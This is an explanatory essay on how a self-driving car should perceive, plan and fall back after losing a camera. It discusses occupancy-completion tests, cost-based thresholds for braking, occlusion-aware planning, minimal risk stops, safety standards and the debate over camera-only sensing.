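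Detectors with equal accuracy can also lead to unequal driving performance, depending on how their misses are distributed. Suppose one detector misses every pedestrian in a random 10% of frames, and another misses the same 10% of pedestrians in every frame. Both find 90% of pedestrians on average. At ten frames per second, the first almost always finds a person within a few tenths of a second, while the second misses one in ten people entirely.

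### What a convincing test of completion would contain

If a nuScenes car loses its front camera, a convincing test would report separate scores for the space the working cameras can see and for the gap left by the lost one, with the mask that divides them fixed before the camera fails. Space that no sensor on the car could see, such as the area behind a van, needs its own score, ideally from a simulator, where the full scene is known. Calibration error should be reported separately for the same three regions.

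Evaluations should report results by class and distance, and count missed and falsely detected objects separately. A pedestrian IoU of 50% could mean that the model found half of each pedestrian's voxels and predicted no false ones, or that it found all of them and predicted an equal number of false ones. The first error could cause a collision and the second needless braking. Separate counts would also help explain why M²-Occ's bicycle score fell.

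Splitting the results this finely requires a lot of data. If a pedestrian is in the gap 2% of the time, the 6,019 annotated moments in the nuScenes validation set contain about 120 such cases. Dividing these into three distance bands leaves about 40 in each, and a measured detection rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because the same person appears in several consecutive moments.

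The completion model should also face three comparisons on the same scenes:

- **The same model with every camera working.** This shows how much accuracy there was to recover.
- **The same model trained with hidden cameras but without the completion step.** This separates the gain from completion from the gain from training, as the M-BEV and SafeMap experiments did.
- **A model with no sensor input.** It could output the most common label for each position in the training data. If completion does no better than this in the gap, it has learned what streets usually look like and is recovering nothing about this one. The text-only model that beat radiologists on questions about X-rays shows how well such a control can do.

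The simulated faults in a test should include glare, dirt, a frozen frame and a shifted camera as well as a blank image, and at least some types should be absent from the training data. Recordings of real faults would also help, because simulations include only the faults their designers thought of.

In the last part of the test, the model would drive. Each scenario would run with and without the fault, as in FADE, and the fault would begin partway through, while the car was moving at normal speed. The control models would drive the same scenarios. The report would list collisions, other violations and unnecessary stops separately. It would also give the distance completed, because a car that stops permanently whenever a camera fails will have very few collisions.

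## Acting on a scene that is partly inferred

A completion model in effect labels a voxel as occupied if its estimated probability of occupancy is above one half. This works well if all errors are equally bad, which is how most accuracy scores count them. For a car, however, hitting a pedestrian is much worse than slowing down for an empty road. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that the best action may be to behave as if the less likely possibility were true. A bank, for example, can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

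### When to slow down

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, worked out when a car should raise a collision alarm. The same reasoning applies to slowing down. Suppose a needless slowdown costs 1 unit and a collision costs 1,000:

| | Path is clear | Someone is in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 1 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that someone is in the path, driving on has an expected cost of p × C_hit, and slowing down has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_slow. Slowing down is cheaper when

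p > C_slow / (C_slow + C_hit)

With these costs the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which is 500 times lower than the usual 50%.

The table assigns no cost to slowing down when someone is there. Elkan objects to this kind of accounting because an action should have the same cost whichever possibility turns out to be true. Here, the car loses the same few seconds either way. Including this cost in both columns changes the threshold to C_slow / C_hit, which is also 0.1%, so the objection matters only when the two costs are similar.

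In the blind-region example, the probability of a pedestrian was 1.6% after the neighbouring cameras had shown nobody. Driving on has an expected cost of 16 units and slowing down costs about 1, so the car should slow down even though the road is probably empty. Any cost ratio above about 60 leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 10, which Motro and colleagues use as an illustration, the threshold would be 9% and the car would keep going.

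The 1.6% is the chance that someone is anywhere in the region, but the rule uses the chance that someone is in the car's path. If a tenth of those pedestrians would be in the path, that chance is 0.16%, which is still above the threshold. If a twentieth would be, it is 0.08% and the car can drive on.

The planner also has to apply the rule to the whole path. Suppose the 0.16% is spread evenly over 100 places where a person could be standing. Each place then has a probability of 0.0016%, far below the threshold, so a planner that checked them one at a time would drive through all of them.

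A threshold this low requires very accurate probabilities. Motro and colleagues show that an error of at most ε in the estimate adds at most ε × (C_slow + C_hit) to the expected cost. An error of one percentage point, which would rarely change a label, can therefore add as much expected cost as ten needless slowdowns. The best-calibrated completion models described earlier had average errors of about two points, and none were tested on whether they could distinguish a 0.05% risk from a 0.5% one.

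Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) compared two warning systems for a simulated robot. The more cautious one caught 98.4% of collision cases, compared with 96.6% for the other, but it also flagged 80% of safe moments as risky, compared with 41%. This means roughly 800 extra false alarms for each extra collision case caught, which is just about worthwhile if a missed collision is considered 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers recommend the less cautious system for most uses, which seems right for a robot whose collisions are minor.

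### Trusting the completion

The simplest response to a lost sensor is to drive on as if the completed scene were real. The best argument for this is that stopping can also be dangerous, and that completion does fairly well at recovering the course of the road, which a car needs most to keep moving. When the front camera was missing, M²-Occ brought the road score back almost to normal. A road that looks empty in the completed scene will also usually be empty.

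A blind region that is usually empty can't be assumed empty. If a car drove through 100 blind regions, each with an independent 1.6% chance of containing a pedestrian, the chance that at least one contained a pedestrian would be about 80%. M²-Occ was also no better at finding cars than the model without completion, and it was worse at finding pedestrians. The completed scene is therefore very poor evidence that the lane is clear, though it is reasonable evidence of where the lane goes.

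### Treating unseen space as possibly occupied

The opposite approach assumes that anything that could be hidden is there. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, describe a method of this kind:

1. Work out the area the sensors can see and overlay it on a road map.
2. Find each place where a lane that crosses or joins the car's route enters that area. Put one imaginary vehicle there.
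3. Give the imaginary vehicle a range of possible states instead of a single one, for example any speed from zero to 10% over the limit.
4. Calculate all the space it could reach in the next couple of seconds, given the limits of tyres and the direction of the lane.
5. Accept the car's next move only if the car could still brake to a safe state afterwards without entering that space. Otherwise, carry out the braking plan from the previous step, which has already passed the check.

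Step 5 makes the method safe, because the car always has a checked way out. In one simulated test, a car approached a junction at 9 metres per second (32 km/h) while a container hid the road to the east. Without the imaginary vehicle, the car noticed real traffic too late to be sure of avoiding a crash. With it, the car slowed early and stopped to give way. When no traffic was coming, the car slowed to about 2.4 metres per second, a jogging pace, before it could see far enough to go.

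In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) reduce the delay with a planner that chooses the plan that works best if nothing appears, but only from plans that leave a safe way to brake if something does. They simulated a car driving at 14 metres per second towards the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. A planner that didn't account for the hidden road couldn't stop in time for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. Adding a separate safety check fixed this, but the car braked hard at the crest whether or not anything was there. The new planner slowed down earlier and avoided the emergency braking.

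Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions involving driverless Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, in which a bus, a truck or an SUV had hidden the other road user. All the injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame.

A car that always assumes the worst may hardly move. A compromise is to assume the worst only for the immediate future. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tested this on nuScenes with a planner that considers several possible futures. When the planner prepared for the worst future during the first second and weighted futures by their probability after that, 0.07% of its plans led to a collision. The rate was 0.17% when it used probabilities throughout and 0.19% when it prepared for the worst throughout. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is about six of the 6,019 validation moments, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

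A dead sensor is a much harder case than a hill or a parked container. The car in Nyberg and colleagues' simulation can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. With a clear view of 15 metres, such a car can drive at about 11 metres per second and still stop for a stationary object. If the front camera is dead and no other sensor covers the road ahead, the clear view and the safe speed are both zero. Creeping forward, which works at the junction, doesn't help because the blind area moves with the car, and older frames help only briefly.

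Both methods also assume that the car has accurate information about which areas it can see. Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception within the line of sight. If a camera froze and the fault went undetected, the planner would treat the road ahead as observed and put no imaginary vehicle there.

### Gathering more evidence

Processing can't reveal whether someone is in the blind region, so the remaining option is to measure that region. A fairly modest sensor would be enough. If this second check misses no more than about one pedestrian in 16 and finds no one, the 1.6% falls below 0.1%.

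*A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev, 2025) combines measurement with completion so that a robot arm can reach a valve behind the pipes under a sink, or an object at the back of a crowded shelf, without vision. The arm detects a collision from unexpected forces on its joints and estimates where on its body it was hit. It then backs off, updates a voxel map and plans again. Space the arm has swept through without contact counts as free, and the estimated point of contact counts as probably occupied.

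This gives a very sparse map, so a neural network completes it. The network has learned from similar cabinets and shelves that, for instance, pipes tend to run the full width of the cabinet. For each possible movement, the planner adds up the distance, a penalty based on past collisions, and a penalty based on the completed map. The completed map can make a movement less attractive, but only a real collision can rule it out.

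Saleem and colleagues compared this with a planner that used touch alone and with one that treated the completed map as fact, ruling out any movement through a voxel with more than an 80% chance of being occupied. The success rates below come from 200 simulated problems per task, and the times are averages over 20 runs per task on a real arm:

| Planner | Success, pipes | Success, shelf | Time, pipes | Time, shelf |
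|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch only | 83% | 52% | 360 s | 408 s |
| Completed map as fact | 82% | 89% | 215 s | 200 s |
| Touch, with completion as a guide | 100% | 94% | 176 s | 138 s |

Completion roughly halved the time for the pipes and cut it by two-thirds for the shelf. Treating the map as fact failed more often because the network sometimes marked open space as blocked, and the planner then found no route. The arm also worked despite imprecise touch sensing, which located contacts to within 4 centimetres only 73% of the time.

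A bump does the arm little harm, so it can learn by bumping into things. If a bump wastes 30 seconds and an unnecessary detour wastes 10, then by the threshold formula the arm should avoid a place only if the chance of hitting something there is above 25%. Wrongly marking space as free is much more serious for a car, so the equivalent rule would let completion add possible obstacles to unmeasured space but never remove them.

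A car can gather more evidence by slowing down, which gives the working sensors more time, or by moving to get a better view. But the gap left by a failed front camera is always centred on the direction of travel. If the car steers towards the shoulder, a side camera begins to cover the lane it is leaving, while the shoulder falls into the gap.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* proposes, as future research, robots that choose their movements and sensors to gain the most information. Some planners already seek a better view around obstacles, but according to *OcclusionCBF* (2026), they generally don't allow for the worst that a hidden moving object might do.

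### Stopping safely

If the car can't get enough evidence, it can stop. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, defines the levels of driving automation. An article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains that, under J3016, a vehicle that can't or shouldn't continue its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition", which basically means stopping. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system has to do this itself. At level 3, the person in the car may have to do it. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), a European glossary entry, points out that a system able to do all the driving may still be unable to bring the vehicle to this condition.

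J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the failure. The Stanford article illustrates the problem with a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. The car can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so the best it can do may be to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. If that counts as a minimal risk condition, then any system that can stop at all qualifies as level 4. The article therefore distinguishes the attainable condition, which is the best this system can manage with its remaining sensors, from the expected condition, which is what a working system could manage in the same vehicle on the same road. After the deer strike, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected one is a stop on the shoulder, and the difference counts as a failure of the system. The distinction is sensible because it prevents a manufacturer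 from lowering the standard it must meet by fitting fewer sensors.

The strongest argument for stopping is that it limits how long the car relies on inference. At 50 km/h, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The last good frame from the failed camera will normally have covered that distance, so completion only has to fill in what might have changed since that frame.

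The harm from stopping depends on where the car stops. Orzechowski and colleagues note that a full stop isn't a safe state for a car that is merging or crossing another lane. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) calls stopping a weak safety guarantee, since other vehicles may be unable to avoid the stopped car. If a stop in a fast lane led to an equally bad crash 0.5% of the time, the expected harm of each stop would rise from 1 unit to 6, and the threshold for stopping would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The threshold would be much lower on a quiet street. A car that can still see to one side should probably slow down first and stop once it is out of traffic.

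Another fallback is to have a person in the driver's seat take over, which isn't possible in a driverless car. Nyberg and colleagues cite Apple's 2023 report to California regulators, which lists 11 occasions when something obstructed the sensors' view and the safety driver had to take control.

### What the safety standards cover

The safety standard that applies to a lost sensor depends on why it was lost. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by inadequate design or performance and excludes faults covered by the ISO 26262 series. So ISO 21448 applies to a camera blinded by low sun and ISO 26262 to one with a broken circuit, even though the planner faces much the same blind region in both cases.

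The measures listed in ISO 21448 include handing over control and restricting what the system may do, which would cover a lower speed limit or a ban on driving in fog. The standard also has a step for setting the acceptable level of remaining risk, where a figure like the 0.1% threshold would fit. ISO published the standard in June 2022 and now lists it as due for revision.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and its scope includes physical damage to sensors. With no supervision assumed, a company can't rely on a driver to notice a lost camera. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the two ISO standards above are insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and presents UL 4600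 as one of the standards that fill the gap.

According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, companies follow UL 4600 voluntarily. For dirty or damaged sensors, the organisation points to a separate standard, UL 4740, for testing whether a LiDAR unit can withstand hazards such as dirt and vehicle fluids. This testing should make sensor failures rarer, but it doesn't determine what the car does after one.

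### Cameras alone or independent sensors

All four responses are easier if another kind of sensor still covers the gap. Whether a car needs one has long been disputed, and Tesla is the main defender of using cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation for switching off radar: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, so Musk was claiming that radar added more confusion than information. He also argued that cameras and neural networks should be able to drive because people drive with eyes and brains.

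The first argument is stronger than its critics tend to admit. In the UP-Fuse segmentation experiments, several fusion models with a failed camera did worse than models that had never used a camera. Radar's ghost targets add a further problem when the threshold for braking is very low. Suppose radar reports an obstacle where the cameras see none, and 99 out of 100 such reports are ghosts. The chance of a real obstacle is 1%, ten times the threshold, so the car would brake every time. But if one in 100 needless stops led to a rear-end crash as bad as hitting the obstacle, the 99 false alarms would cause 1,089 units of harm and the one real detection would prevent 1,000. Removing the radar would then be slightly safer than braking for every such report.

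The case for independent sensors is that disagreement between them is a problem with how a system combines them. A fusion method that accounts for how reliable each sensor is should rarely perform worse when another is added. UP-Fuse, which accounts for the reliability of its camera features, removed most of the performance loss from a failed camera. That result is for cameras and LiDAR, so it doesn't prove that Tesla could have made its radar useful, but it weakens the idea that disagreement between sensors is a reason to have only one kind.

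Musk's comparison with human drivers shows that light carries enough information for driving when there is enough of it to see by. It is weak evidence about driving in fog or glare, where people also crash and where the NHTSA investigation of Tesla is concentrated. Jalopnik replies that a car that can sense more than a person should do so, and that low visibility has little effect on radar or LiDAR. The second claim is fair for radar but overstated for LiDAR, since fog scatters its beam as well. Radar's advantage in low visibility also doesn't establish that it would have prevented the crashes under investigation.

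The case for independent sensors is much stronger for a car that has already lost a camera. In the blind-region example, if a radar that detects 95% of pedestrians reported none there, the 1.6% risk would fall to 0.08%, just under the threshold, and the car could keep driving. This assumes that the radar's misses are unrelated to the camera's failure. A camera-only car with no other view of that region would have to slow down or stop, however good its completion model was.
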